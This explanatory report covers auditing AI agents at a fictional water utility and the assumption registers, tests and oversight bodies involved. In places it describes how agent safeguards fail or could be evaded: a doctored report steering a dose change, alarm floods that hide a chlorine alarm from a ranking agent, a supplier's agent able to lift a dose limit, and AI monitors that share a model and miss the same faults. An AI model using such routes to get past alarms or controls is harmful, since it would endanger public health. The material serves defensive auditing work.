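Patching has similar problems. Updating a controller may mean restarting it, which can interrupt the process, and the new version may not work with older equipment. The August advisory tells operators to install critical patches as soon as possible, but also to test updates before using them in production. In the security vendor TXOne's *Annual OT/ICS Cybersecurity Report*, only 24 per cent of surveyed organisations kept more than 90 per cent of their equipment covered by updates, partly because of compatibility problems.

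Dragos' *SANS State of OT Security 2025* warns that ordinary IT discovery tools often scan devices in ways that can disrupt industrial processes, so an auditor searching for unapproved equipment should first ask the plant engineers which methods are safe.

Repairs can also take much longer than manual operation can last. SANS (2025) found that nearly 20 per cent of incidents took more than a month to remediate. A water company that can run by hand for 48 hours may therefore have to cut service or reconnect equipment it doesn't yet fully trust. It should decide in advance which it would do, and what checks it would require before reconnecting.

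### A shift without the agent

A company can find out how much it depends on an agent by running one process without it for a shift. Chlorine dosing at a few stations would be a reasonable start. Plant managers choose a quiet day, bring in an extra engineer and agree on conditions for stopping the test. The ordinary controllers and safety systems stay on, because the aim is to remove only the agent.

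The agent can keep running if only an observer sees its output and it cannot send anything to staff or other systems. If it flags a serious problem that staff have missed, the observer can step in. The observer also records problems that staff catch and the agent misses. Staff should avoid other AI tools during the shift and write down each time they would have used one, which may reveal tools the company didn't know about.

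For each task, the observer records whether staff finished it on time, finished it late or couldn't do it, and why. Suppose staff finish 33 of 40 tasks on time and five late, but can't do the other two. They can't work out the right dose after heavy rain because the engineer who used to do it has retired, and they can't tell whether a sensor is due for calibration because the schedule exists only in the agent's software.

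To fix the first problem, the company needs to write down the method, train at least two people and have them practise. It could fix the second by printing the schedule every week. It should then repeat the test on a night shift with a less experienced crew, since managers tend to choose their best people for a trial. Eight hours without the agent won't show whether staff could manage for a week, so the company should lengthen later tests as staff improve.

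## How is an audit carried out?

Suppose the water company, which runs 60 pump stations across a region, now uses three AI agents. One schedules maintenance and clears work orders for planners such as Ortiz. Another ranks alarms and shows the control-room operator the 15 it rates most urgent. The third belongs to the firm that supplied the pump controllers. It has taken over that firm's help desk and can log in to a controller remotely to diagnose a fault. The example is fictional, including its people and test results.

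The audit team chooses one action that could harm the public and follows it from the first request to its physical effect. Checking everything the agents touch would take months and produce a list that few people would read. The team starts with a change to the chlorine dose at station 3, because too much or too little chlorine could make people ill. It can later do the same for another action, such as closing a valve.

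The team starts by collecting basic facts about each agent. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, suggests asking who the agent is, what it may do right now, why a system allowed a particular action, what the agent read beforehand, and whether the company can stop it and reconstruct what happened. The team can answer most of these questions for the scheduling agent from the company's own logs. For the help-desk agent, the team knows only the name of the supplier's account. This gap is a finding because the help-desk agent can reach a controller. Goli also points out that an agent that only summarises public documents would need much less scrutiny.

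### From a work order to the water

The team picks a real dose change from last month. At each stage, it asks to see the record or the equipment, since a diagram may be out of date. It finds this sequence:

1. A contractor uploads a report that recommends more chlorine at station 3.
2. The scheduling agent reads the report while clearing a work order, and requests 1.6 milligrams per litre instead of 1.4.
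3. The approval system treats any change of up to 0.5 as routine and approves it automatically.
4. The maintenance system sends the new setting to the control-room software, which writes it to the controller at station 3.
5. The controller speeds up the dosing pump until the chlorine sensor reads 1.6.
6. If the reading ever passes 2.5, the sensor raises an alarm, and the ranking agent either includes it in the operator's 15 or leaves it out.

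The controller also rejects any setting above 2.0, and several people cite this limit as the reason a bad request couldn't do much harm. The team asks where the limit is stored and who can change it. It is an ordinary setting in the controller, and the supplier's account can change it remotely. The help-desk agent doesn't appear in the sequence because it has no part in a normal dose change, yet it can remove the limit. At each step, the team should therefore ask who can alter the safeguard as well as who handles the request.

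An audit should also consider mistakes in both directions. The guidance on operational technology from CISA and its partners includes a fictional assessment of an AI system that predicts generator failures. The only risk the assessment lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. But the system could also wrongly predict that a failing generator can wait, which might cause a power cut. Likewise, a team that thinks only about too much chlorine could miss a request that leaves the water with too little disinfectant.

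### What would have stopped a mistake?

Next, the team talks separately to people who work at each stage. It asks them about specific mistakes that someone caught, and whether anyone would catch the same mistakes if they happened tonight.

The plant engineer says she used to phone when numbers looked odd. A technician says a man on the supplier's help desk always called the control room before logging in to a controller, but those calls stopped last autumn.

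The calls stopped because the supplier had replaced its help desk with an agent. The contract had never required the calls, so the supplier broke no rule and had no reason to tell anyone. No scan of the company's network could have found this change, because it happened at another firm and involved phone calls.

These accounts are only leads, so the team checks the control room's phone records, which show 31 calls from the help desk in the year before the calls stopped. The team also asks what happened as a result of the calls. In two cases, the operator had asked the supplier to wait because someone was working on the pump. The calls had therefore prevented a conflict about twice a year, which is more useful to know than that the technician felt things were safer before.

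### Statements that an observation could disprove

The team's notes are now full of phrases such as "access is controlled". Nobody could disprove this, because after any incident the company could say access was controlled, but not well enough. The team rewrites it as "no agent can change a pump setting without a named operator's approval". A single change in a controller's log with no matching approval from a person would disprove that.

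The team also has to define "approval", since the automatic rule records one for every routine request. It decides to count an approval only if someone on that day's rota opened the request first. The logs may show that no agent has changed a setting without approval, but that could be because no agent has tried. To find out whether an agent can, somebody has to attempt a change without approval.

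The team needs to rewrite other vague phrases as statements that an observation could prove wrong. "Alarms are monitored" becomes "the ranking agent always includes a high-chlorine alarm in the 15 it shows". "Supplier access is secure" becomes "nobody can raise a pump's dose limit from outside the station". If the team can't think of an observation that would prove a statement wrong, it should ask whoever made the statement for an example of what they meant.

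The audit team treats each written policy as another assumption and looks for the setting or log entry that would confirm it. Goli notes that a least-privilege policy doesn't prove an agent had least privilege when an incident happened.

### Which assumptions to test first

A single trace might yield 25 assumptions, and the team may have time to test only six in a month. So the team rates each one by how much damage it would cause if false and how uncertain they are about it.

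The team bases its rating of doubt on evidence because people tend to underrate doubt about familiar equipment. Doubt is low if someone has tested the assumption directly in the past three months, medium if there are only records, and high if there is only somebody's assurance. It is also high if two members of staff disagree.

Companies often score such ratings from 1 to 5 and multiply them, which can put the wrong item first. Suppose the team gives the dose limit 5 for damage and 2 for doubt, which makes 10. It gives the assumption that the scheduling agent orders the right spare parts 3 for damage and 4 for doubt, which makes 12, so the spare parts come first. But suppose a damage score of 5 stands for $10 million and 3 for $50,000, while a doubt score of 2 means a 10 per cent chance that the assumption is false and 4 means 50 per cent. The expected losses are

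dose limit: $10,000,000 × 0.10 = $1,000,000

spare parts: $50,000 × 0.50 = $25,000

The dose limit matters 40 times as much. The scores gave the wrong answer because they only rank the items. The real difference between a 3 and a 5 is a factor of 200, but multiplying the scores makes it a factor of less than two.

Multiplying also treats each assumption as if it would fail alone. The approval step and the alarm list might each get a moderate score, but if both fail on the same night, a wrong dose reaches the water and nobody sees the alarm.

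The team first sorts the assumptions by how much damage their failure could cause. It then tests every assumption whose failure could make people ill, except those tested recently, starting with the most doubtful. A test that takes ten minutes can be run earlier.

### Testing without harming the plant

CISA recommends testing an AI system first on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic equipment, and only then in the working plant. The second stage can include "hardware in the loop", which here would mean a real pump controller connected to a computer that simulates the pump and the water. An audit team can follow the same order.

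To test the dose limit, the team takes a spare controller from the stores and logs in remotely with the same permissions as the supplier's agent. The team raises the limit from 2.0 to 5.0 in under a minute. To test the approval step safely, the team blocks the route to the pumps and sends a faulty request for a summer dose in January. The automatic rule approves the request in two seconds.

The team can stop both tests there. Each test produced a result that its assumption ruled out, so further trials would add nothing. Supporting an assumption takes much more work than disproving one.

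### What do 60 clean trials show?

To test the alarm-ranking agent, the team takes the alarm records of 60 past shifts from different seasons. It adds one high-chlorine alarm to each record at a random moment and runs a copy of the agent on the altered records. The agent ranks the added alarm in the top 15 every time.

If the agent misses such an alarm with probability p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an upper limit on p with 95 per cent confidence, the team finds the value at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

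(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 60 trials, 3/n is 5 per cent, and the exact figure is 4.9 per cent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* draws surgeons' attention to this "rule of three", which it credits to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, and warns them not to assume that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

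Sixty clean trials therefore support, at most, the claim that the agent misses under 5 per cent of these alarms. If the plant has 40 such alarms a year, a 5 per cent rate would mean two missed. To support a claim of under 1 per cent, the team would need 300 clean trials. A single miss in 60 would raise the upper limit to about 8 per cent.

The rule depends on conditions that are easy to break. According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a page from a statistics textbook, the trials must be independent, have only two possible outcomes and share a constant probability. Sixty copies of the same quiet Sunday would be closer to one trial than to 60. If the supplier updated the agent after the thirtieth trial, the team would have 30 results for each version instead of 60 for one.

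The upper limit can also mislead if the company uses it as an estimate. Suppose another control failed 30 times in 1,000 trials. Its failure rate is probably near 3 per cent, with a 95 per cent upper limit of about 4 per cent. If the company compares its controls by upper limit, the ranking agent looks worse at 5 per cent, even though it has never missed. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such attempts to be conservative may backfire when people use the numbers in later decisions. They recommend combining the trial results with what people already know.

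Choosing a starting estimate of the failure rate can be difficult when people know little. After 60 trials without a failure, two standard ways of expressing that initial ignorance give average estimates of about 1.6 and 0.8 per cent, a twofold difference. Prior knowledge is more useful for a simple fixed rule in a controller, whose program an engineer can read, than for an agent whose developer may change it next month.

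### Why the rule fails against an attacker

The calculation describes accidents, but an attacker can look for weak points and keep trying. If the agent missed only 1 per cent of chlorine alarms, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one miss.

An attacker who learns from each attempt would do better. He might discover that 20 lesser alarms at once push the chlorine alarm into sixteenth place, and then cause such a burst every time. The agent could then miss nearly all the alarms. The 60 clean trials would not have revealed this, because none included such a burst.

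The team has to test this differently, by giving a skilled tester a copy of the agent and two days to try to hide a chlorine alarm. If the tester succeeds, the company knows what to repair. If not, the register should record that this tester failed in two days with these tools, without converting the result into a percentage.

Such a result can become outdated quickly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built to be hard to break into. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, and a typical success by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 in model use. Applying the rule of three to Sol's failures could have set an upper limit only on Sol's own success rate, however many times it had failed.

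AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network, so the result doesn't show that these models could break into any well-defended company. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports an official's view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

A favourable result can also depend on the test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI used a different network and may have defined "hardened" differently, so the findings don't necessarily conflict. Still, a company that had used Irregular's finding to support an entry in its register should have reopened that entry when AISI published its finding.

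### Keep, repair, replace, accept or withdraw

After each test, the company decides what to do. It repairs the approval step by removing chlorine from the automatic rule, so that an engineer again reads about eight requests a day. It will have to test the step again, because the engineer may not read them carefully.

A fixed rule now puts every high-chlorine alarm at the top of the operator's screen, and the ranking agent orders the rest. The agent passed its test, but "under 5 per cent" isn't good enough for an alarm this serious, and the fixed rule has almost no downside.

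The company withdraws the help-desk agent's access to controllers because the supplier can't explain what the agent reads or how to stop it. A person at the supplier will do the work instead, though more slowly, and must phone the control room first. This time, the company writes the call requirement into the contract.

It keeps the arrangement for sensor maintenance. The scheduling software already prevents the agent from booking both chlorine sensors at a station for the same day, and it did so in 300 trial schedules.

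An old supplier portal is harder to judge. A tester with $1,500 for model fees failed to get from the portal to the maintenance system, but one failure is weak evidence that an attacker would fail too. The portal will close in June, and replacing it sooner would delay the chlorine repairs. The company accepts the risk until then, and a named director signs for it.

The team records all this in an assumption register. These six rows show its state in late January 2027:

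| Assumption | Dependent control | Owner | Test | Result | Signpost | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent can change a chlorine setting without a named operator's approval | Approval step | Operations manager | Harmless faulty requests | False: a rule approved the first in two seconds | Approvals within five seconds of a request | Lapsed; retest by 12 February 2027 |
| Nobody can raise a pump's dose limit from outside the station | Maximum dose in the controller | Controls engineer | Remote login to a spare controller | False: limit raised from 2.0 to 5.0 | A remote session that changes a controller's settings | Lapsed; retest by 5 February 2027 |
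| The ranking agent always includes a high-chlorine alarm in its top 15 | Operator's response to alarms | Control-room supervisor | 60 replayed shifts | No misses: supports "under 5%" | An operator finds a serious alarm outside the top 15 | 20 April 2027 |
| The scheduling agent cannot book both chlorine sensors at a station for one day | Backup sensor | Maintenance manager | 300 trial schedules | No clashes: supports "under 1%" | A technician finds the other sensor already off | 21 January 2028 |
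| An attacker with $1,500 in model fees cannot get from the supplier portal to the maintenance system | Separation of the two systems | IT security manager | One attack with that budget | Attack failed: weak evidence | A published test shows a cheaper attack on a similar system | 22 April 2027 |
| The night shift can run chlorine dosing for 12 hours without any agent | Manual fallback | Shift manager | A night without agents | Not yet tested; a day shift managed eight hours | An experienced operator leaves | Unproven; test by 26 February 2027 |

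The company treats the night-shift assumption as false until someone tests it, and keeps a second engineer on call in the meantime. Otherwise an untested assumption could stay in the register for a year and appear as well supported as the others.

### How long does a result last?

Nguyen proposes a yearly review, which is probably too slow for assumptions that depend on what AI models can do. He also suggests updating the register between reviews, but that helps only if somebody is looking for assumptions that no longer hold.

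AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI measures length by how long a human expert would take, and counts a task length as within a model's reach if the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time. If a quantity doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t ÷ d) in t months:

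in a year: 2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9

in a quarter: 2^(3 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 1.6

AISI, for example, estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. A model 5.9 times better on this measure could do tasks that take an expert more than an hour and a half.

The estimate is rough. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, or 2.8-fold growth a year, and it revised the estimate within three months. Leaving out any single model changes the February estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or 7.6-fold to 5.3-fold growth a year. Only six of the test tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the trend, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster one.

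AISI also says its curve is not a prediction, and a model that can complete tasks 5.9 times as long isn't 5.9 times as likely to break into a water company. But even the slowest of these estimates implies that attackers' tools will change a great deal between annual reviews. In December 2026, AISI saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

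Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the Zero Energy result in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, Help Net Security reports. An analysis from late December 2025 was then eleven months old and not yet due for review under a yearly schedule.

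The company can set the interval between tests by deciding how much change it will tolerate in that time. If it will let attackers' abilities grow by half, the interval is 4.7 × log₂(1.5), or about 2.7 months. Testing every three months is close enough and easier to remember.

Shorter intervals don't solve the whole problem, because abilities can jump suddenly. A company that had tested its defences with Sol one week might have needed to start again the next, when Astra came out. Abilities can also jump between versions of the same model. In AISI's tests, a later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, an attack exercise that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. The company's own changes can also make a recent test out of date, for example if it gives the scheduling agent permission to order parts.

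A workable rule is that an assumption expires on its date or at the first relevant event, whichever comes first, and the company then treats it as false until someone tests it again. The dates can depend on what the assumption is about:

- three months if it depends on what an AI model or an attacker can do
- six months if it depends on people's skills and habits
- twelve months if it depends on equipment or fixed software

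The triggering events include a new model or version, a new tool, a new permission, a change to an approval threshold, and the departure of someone whose knowledge a control relies on. Unlike a signpost, such an event doesn't necessarily mean that the assumption is failing. A new model may turn out to be harmless, but the old test did not cover it.

An event should affect only the rows that depend on what changed, so a new version of the ranking agent doesn't affect the row for the supplier portal. If the agent's supplier issues an update every two weeks, the control-room supervisor can run ten replayed shifts as soon as each update arrives. By the rule of three, ten clean trials support only a failure rate under 30 per cent, so they aren't enough to renew the expiry date. They would still catch a serious fault. If the new version missed half the chlorine alarms, the chance of ten clean trials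 would be less than one in a thousand. The supervisor then has two weeks to run the full 60 trials, and operators check the complete alarm list until those are done.

The company also has to hear about the events. CISA says AI vendors should disclose any sign that their system can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The company can require this in its contracts, along with notice of model changes. A small utility can rely partly on other organizations to report outside events. For example, WaterISAC, which passes security information to water utilities, published its notice *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) one day after the guidance came out. The NCSC expects freely downloadable models to match Astra's hacking abilities during 2027, so the company can already list that as an event for its supplier portal.

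### Would the register help an attacker?

Anyone who stole the register above would learn that the supplier's account can raise the dose limit, and that nobody has tested the night shift. CISA warns that network diagrams, asset inventories and safety information are highly valuable to attackers and remain so for years. The register combines much of that information with a record of what went wrong in testing.

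Register entries about how people work need the most protection, because no scan would reveal that no one reads a chlorine change after 6 p.m. or that only one engineer knows how to dose by hand. Secrecy does less to protect a neglected portal on the internet. An attacker's agents can find it for a few dollars, so leaving it out of the register hides it mainly from the company.

The company can store the full register on a system that none of its agents can read, and limit each owner to their own rows. Directors can work from a version that lists the assumption, the owner and the decision but leaves out the station, the account and the method of testing. Staff shouldn't paste entries into an outside chatbot to tidy the wording, since CISA advises against sharing sensitive data with models that other organisations host. The team can hold back a serious finding until someone has fixed the problem,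 as it would with the dose limit.

These precautions can make errors in the register harder to catch. The technician who knew about the phone calls might be the person best placed to spot one, but he may no longer be allowed to see the register. The team can work around this by going back to him with questions about his own work. Some risk of theft will remain, and the company has to weigh it against the risk of leaving the dose limit open because nobody wrote it down.

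### What about assumptions that nobody thinks of?

A more basic objection is that people can't list assumptions they don't know they are making. Even specialists miss some. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with help from a security company, and the NCSC helped to review the design. Help Net Security reports that the network's router still had a faulty setting that let the models make outside connections look as if they came from inside. This let them reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines meant to stand in the way.

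No audit can eliminate this problem, but some methods reduce it. Tracing a real action revealed the help-desk agent, which nobody had mentioned when describing how the company changes a dose. End-to-end tests also help, because a planted request that gets through exposes a failure even if nobody had listed its cause.

The team can roughly estimate how many assumptions it has missed by having two groups list them separately. Suppose one group lists 20, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's 20. If its 15 are also half of all the assumptions, the total is about 30. The groups have found 25 between them, so about five are missing. The real number is probably higher, because both groups will tend to notice the obvious assumptions and overlook the same obscure ones. Including an outsider in one of the groups, such as an engineer from another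 utility, makes the estimate a little more reliable.

Some protections work even if the team missed the cause of a failure. A dose limit that nobody can change remotely will stop an excessive dose whether the cause is a doctored report, an agent's mistake or a typing error. If the company can't find every assumption, it has more reason to spend money on limits like this and on staff who can run the plant by hand.

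After each near-miss, the team checks whether the register had a row for the assumption that failed. If there was a row but nobody acted on its signpost, the owner needs more time or authority. If there was no row, the team adds one and asks who could have told it about the assumption beforehand. If most of a year's near-misses match no row, the team has probably been talking to the wrong people.

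## Who should carry out the audit and answer for it?

The people who set up the automatic rule know the most about the water company's approval step. An audit team needs their knowledge but shouldn't depend on them to report that the rule was a mistake. The company therefore has to decide separately who does the testing and who must answer if nobody acts on the results.

| Candidate | What they can see | What they can compel | What they would rather not find |
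|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff | Accounts, logs and settings | Changes to systems they run | A hole in a control they built |
| Internal audit | Any department's records, but often little about the plant | A written reply from managers | A failure in something they passed last year |
| Board's risk committee | Mostly what managers bring to it | Spending and deadlines | A fault in a project the board approved |
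| Outside assessor | Whatever the contract covers, and how other companies compare | Very little alone | Anything that might lose the client |
| Sector regulator | Patterns across many utilities | Repairs and fines, where the law allows | A failure that its own rules permitted |
| National office | Dependencies between sectors | Whatever its statute allows | Evidence against the government's policy |

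No single group can do the whole job. At the water company, plant and security staff could run the tests, because they know how to do so safely. An internal auditor would choose the samples, watch the tests and write up the results. The operations manager would make the repairs, and the board's risk committee would answer for any repairs the company left undone.

Nguyen gives the committee the job because it already answers for the company's largest commitments. Similarly, the law firm Covington's *Eight Key Considerations for Lawyers Addressing Cyber Risks* (2026) suggests that organisations re-evaluate their risk programmes for AI-enabled threats and brief the board and its committees. But managers usually write those briefings. If the operations manager reports that "approval controls are operating", the directors won't learn that software does the approving. The auditor should be able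 to send findings to the committee without the manager editing them.

A small utility may have no internal auditor or risk committee, only a town council and a part-time IT contractor. Two neighbouring utilities could audit each other. Each would get an engineer who can recognise a wrong chemical dose and didn't write the rules being audited. But the engineers may be lenient if their own utility expects to be audited by the other next year.

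### Is ONCD the right national office?

Nguyen chose ONCD for the federal inventory because it looks across agencies and can notice assumptions that no single agency would. But its role is advisory, even on agencies' cybersecurity budgets, as Lawfare explains. Under the statute (GovInfo), the president can also dismiss the director at will, which could make it awkward for the director to report that one of the president's policies depends on an assumption that no longer holds.

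Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, doubts that the national cyber director's office was coordinating the government's response to AI cyber risk at all. In spring 2026, the White House drafted an executive order on cyber resilience and the testing of AI models before release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly pushed for it because he thought Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, was moving too slowly. Trump withdrew the order hours before he was due to sign it, without warning either man. Frazier takes much of this account from press reports with unnamed sources, so what each official wanted is less certain than the fact that the order was withdrawn.

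ONCD is also small. Frazier puts its staff at 85, which would be about five people for each of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors if everyone dropped their other work. It has also struggled with a simpler inventory. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, asked it to fill gaps in the data on the size and cost of the federal cyber workforce. By April 2026, ONCD had not identified any steps it had taken to do so, and it said it depended on other offices to issue guidance.

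The White House replaced Cairncross in November, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. MeriTalk reports that Jay Clayton is acting director while the nominee, Kirsten Davies, awaits Senate confirmation. Clayton is also director of national intelligence and chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force. The office has little power of its own, so his standing with the president may help, but he has two other jobs.

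Frazier wants Congress to give the director "primary responsibility" for national cyber strategy, much as it gave the US trade representative the lead on trade. That might eventually make ONCD strong enough, but probably not within Nguyen's six months.

It would be quicker for the White House budget office to order the inventory and ONCD to compile it. They already divide the work this way for the post-quantum inventory, which agencies send to ONCD and CISA. FedScoop's *White House looks to pilot AI, ‘empower CISOs’* reports that Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer at the budget office, has said existing policies don't account for the risks of the AI era. Nextgov's *AI advances are pushing governments to treat cyberattacks as routine* (2026) reports that he is working with NIST and CISA to turn technical guidance into agency policy faster, but has given no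 timeline. An order from the budget office would cover federal systems but not a private water company.

### Independent of whom, and of what?

Auditors usually treat independence as a yes-or-no question about people and money. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, argue that this is too simple for AI agents. They grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions:

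- **Who controls the auditor?** An agent that reviews itself scores 0, another team in the same company 1, an outside firm that the company pays 2, and an auditor that a third party such as a regulator appoints and pays 3.
- **What does the auditor run on?** An auditing agent with the same model, tools and host as the agent it audits scores 0. The top grade requires that they share no trained component.
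- **Who could have altered the evidence?** The agent's own account scores 0 and the provider's ordinary logs 1. Logs that reveal tampering to an outside witness score 2. Records from protected hardware that proves which code was running score 3.

The audit's overall grade is its lowest score. If a regulator's auditor used the water company's model to read the agent's own account of its work, the audit would score 0.

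If a second agent checks the scheduling agent's work but runs on the same model, the same doctored report will probably mislead both. Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the possible effect with a mathematical model. They assume that, of 100 faults the first agent misses, 90 have a cause that also defeats the second. The second agent catches an average of 9.9 of the other ten. If the internal team then reports 60 per cent of these, that is about six of the original 100.

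The 90 and 60 per cent figures are assumptions rather than measurements, and other plausible choices give anything from 2 to 16 faults. The calculation also leaves out any faults the human team would find without the agent. It is a reason to ask which AI model an auditing agent uses, but it doesn't estimate how well audits perform.

Adding more AI checkers helps less than their number suggests. If n checkers make errors with a correlation of ρ, they are worth about as much as

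n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried roughly two independent votes, which implies a ρ of about 0.44. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than three. Those judges were scoring text, though, and nobody has shown that auditing agents are equally correlated.

A short program that compares each controller setting with the list of human approvals would avoid this problem, because it has no trained model to fool. It would still miss changes that never reach its log. If the log leaves out the supplier's remote sessions, the auditor can't conclude from it that the supplier changed nothing, even if nobody has altered the log. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to come with a statement of what it covers.

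Their single grade can mislead a company. In the model, an in-house team with different AI tools and protected records finds and reports at least 51.6 per cent of each kind of fault. An outside firm that runs the company's own model on tamper-evident logs finds and reports only 8.9 per cent for most kinds. Scores of 2, 2 and 2, the provisional minimum for high-risk systems, give 45.8 per cent. The in-house team does better than that, but its overall grade of 1 would still fail the minimum. The company should therefore ask for all three scores. It should also ask who will sign the report, because Ghanem and Al-Bander insist that a named person have the authority to withhold approval.

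### Can software keep the audit up to date?

*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) proposes continuous automated assurance to catch failures between tests. An organisation breaks each legal duty or policy into specific claims, links each claim to controls, and links each control to evidence that software can mark as pass or fail. If a control fails, every claim that depends on it also fails.

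At the water company, software could check for a named operator's approval each time a chlorine setting changed. If it found none, the operations manager would find out within minutes instead of at the next audit.

Cybersecurity made a similar move, from periodic checklists to continuous monitoring of controls, and Lupo and colleagues think AI assurance should follow. They compared thirteen existing frameworks and found that these lacked the automation continuous monitoring would require. Their own framework reached level 4, "posture-ready", but they had also designed the benchmark used for the comparison. Their worked example applies Australian guidelines to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, so it provides little evidence about agents that control physical equipment such as pumps.

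Continuous checks would work for some assumptions in the water company's register, such as the one about remote changes to the dose limit. They couldn't show whether the night shift can run the plant by hand, and they would not have detected that a supplier's help desk had stopped phoning. The company can automate the checks it already knows it needs and use the time saved to look for assumptions it has missed. It also has to make someone responsible for responding to failed checks, or the results will go unread.

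The Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that nobody can yet reliably reconstruct what information an AI system had, or how its owner had configured it, when it made a past decision. The company should therefore save a copy of what an agent read at the time of each consequential request.

### Do existing rules already require this?

Several laws and standards require parts of an assumption audit. Four of the main ones differ in whether they mention assumptions at all.

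| Rule | Who must follow it | Must they write assumptions down? | Must they revisit them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's risk management framework and its guide to risk assessment | US federal agencies; optional for others | Yes | Yes, when they update an assessment |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Mainly suppliers of the AI system, from December 2027 | Yes, for the system's design | Partly, through continuing risk management |
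| EU NIS2 directive | Medium and large operators in sectors such as energy, water and health | Not expressly | Not expressly, but they must assess whether controls work |
| North American grid standards | Owners and operators of the main power grid | No | No, but they must review controls on a schedule |

NIST comes closest to requiring such an audit. Its framework calls for organisations to make explicit the assumptions behind their risk decisions, and its guide calls for analysts to reconfirm those assumptions when they update an assessment. But an analyst can reconfirm an assumption by rereading it, and neither document calls for her to send a faulty request and see who stops it. NIST's separate, voluntary framework for AI risk also calls for organisations to document assumptions about a system's purposes, uses and risks.

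The AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to document its main design choices and the assumptions behind them. In infrastructure, high-risk systems are those used as safety components, for example in supplying water or electricity. The water company's alarm-ranking agent might qualify. The scheduling agent probably wouldn't, even though it could have taken both chlorine sensors out of service on the same day. Suppliers of these systems generally assess their own compliance. The Act also requires automatic logs, but Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that it doesn't require them to be tamper-evident. In June 2026 the EU postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027, so for now an operator that wants this information has to ask for it in a contract.

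NIS2 is more useful for deciding who should answer for the audit. It requires a company's management to approve and oversee its cybersecurity measures, and managers can be liable if the company fails to comply. NIS2 also requires companies to assess whether those measures work. An auditor could present an assumption audit as a way to meet that duty, but an ordinary review of the company's controls would probably be enough.

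The grid standards mostly require controls and proof that those controls exist, but they also contain an assumption that only the regulator can revisit. A power plant generally moves into a more demanding category at 1,500 megawatts, which makes sense if an attacker can manage only a few targets at once. An attacker with cheap agents could try to attack ten 200-megawatt plants at once, which together exceed that threshold.

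A 2018 US law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to automated systems, and to review the assessment at least every five years. Five years is far too long to leave any assumption about what an AI model can do unreviewed.

### Should the audit be compulsory?

Ewbank calls for mandatory minimum requirements because a utility doesn't bear all the losses from its own failures. If the water company saves money by leaving its dose limit open to remote changes, its customers take most of the risk.

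Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, partly agrees. He writes that market forces alone won't produce the security the country needs, partly because much of the benefit goes to other people. But he prefers a bargain in which companies demonstrate good security practice and the government offers incentives, legal certainty and shared capabilities.

In a 2026 study, Clinton's group asked security chiefs in defence, energy, health, finance and IT, but not water, what was going wrong as their companies adopted AI. The group then used AI tools to find what the five sector reports had in common. Clinton reports that all five sectors preferred incentives matched to risk over uniform mandates. Security chiefs could be expected to prefer incentives because their employers would have to obey the mandates, so the result is better evidence of what large operators would accept than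 of what would work.

The study's more important finding is that there is no market of assessors with enough scale and competence, and that nearly every proposed incentive depends on independent assessment. The shortage is therefore as much a problem for incentives as for mandates, since an insurer that offers a discount for an audit needs someone to check it. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems. If one team could assess 25 a year, assessing them all annually would take 2,000 teams, and assessing only the 10,000 or so largest would take 400.

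The Pentagon has already had this problem with its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which sets security requirements for defence contractors. In July 2026, it suspended the phase that would have required many of them to pass outside audits. Suppliers had complained of costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars and long waits for auditors, according to CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) also cites a shortage of assessors. Davies, now the nominee to lead ONCD, ordered the suspension as the Pentagon's chief information officer.

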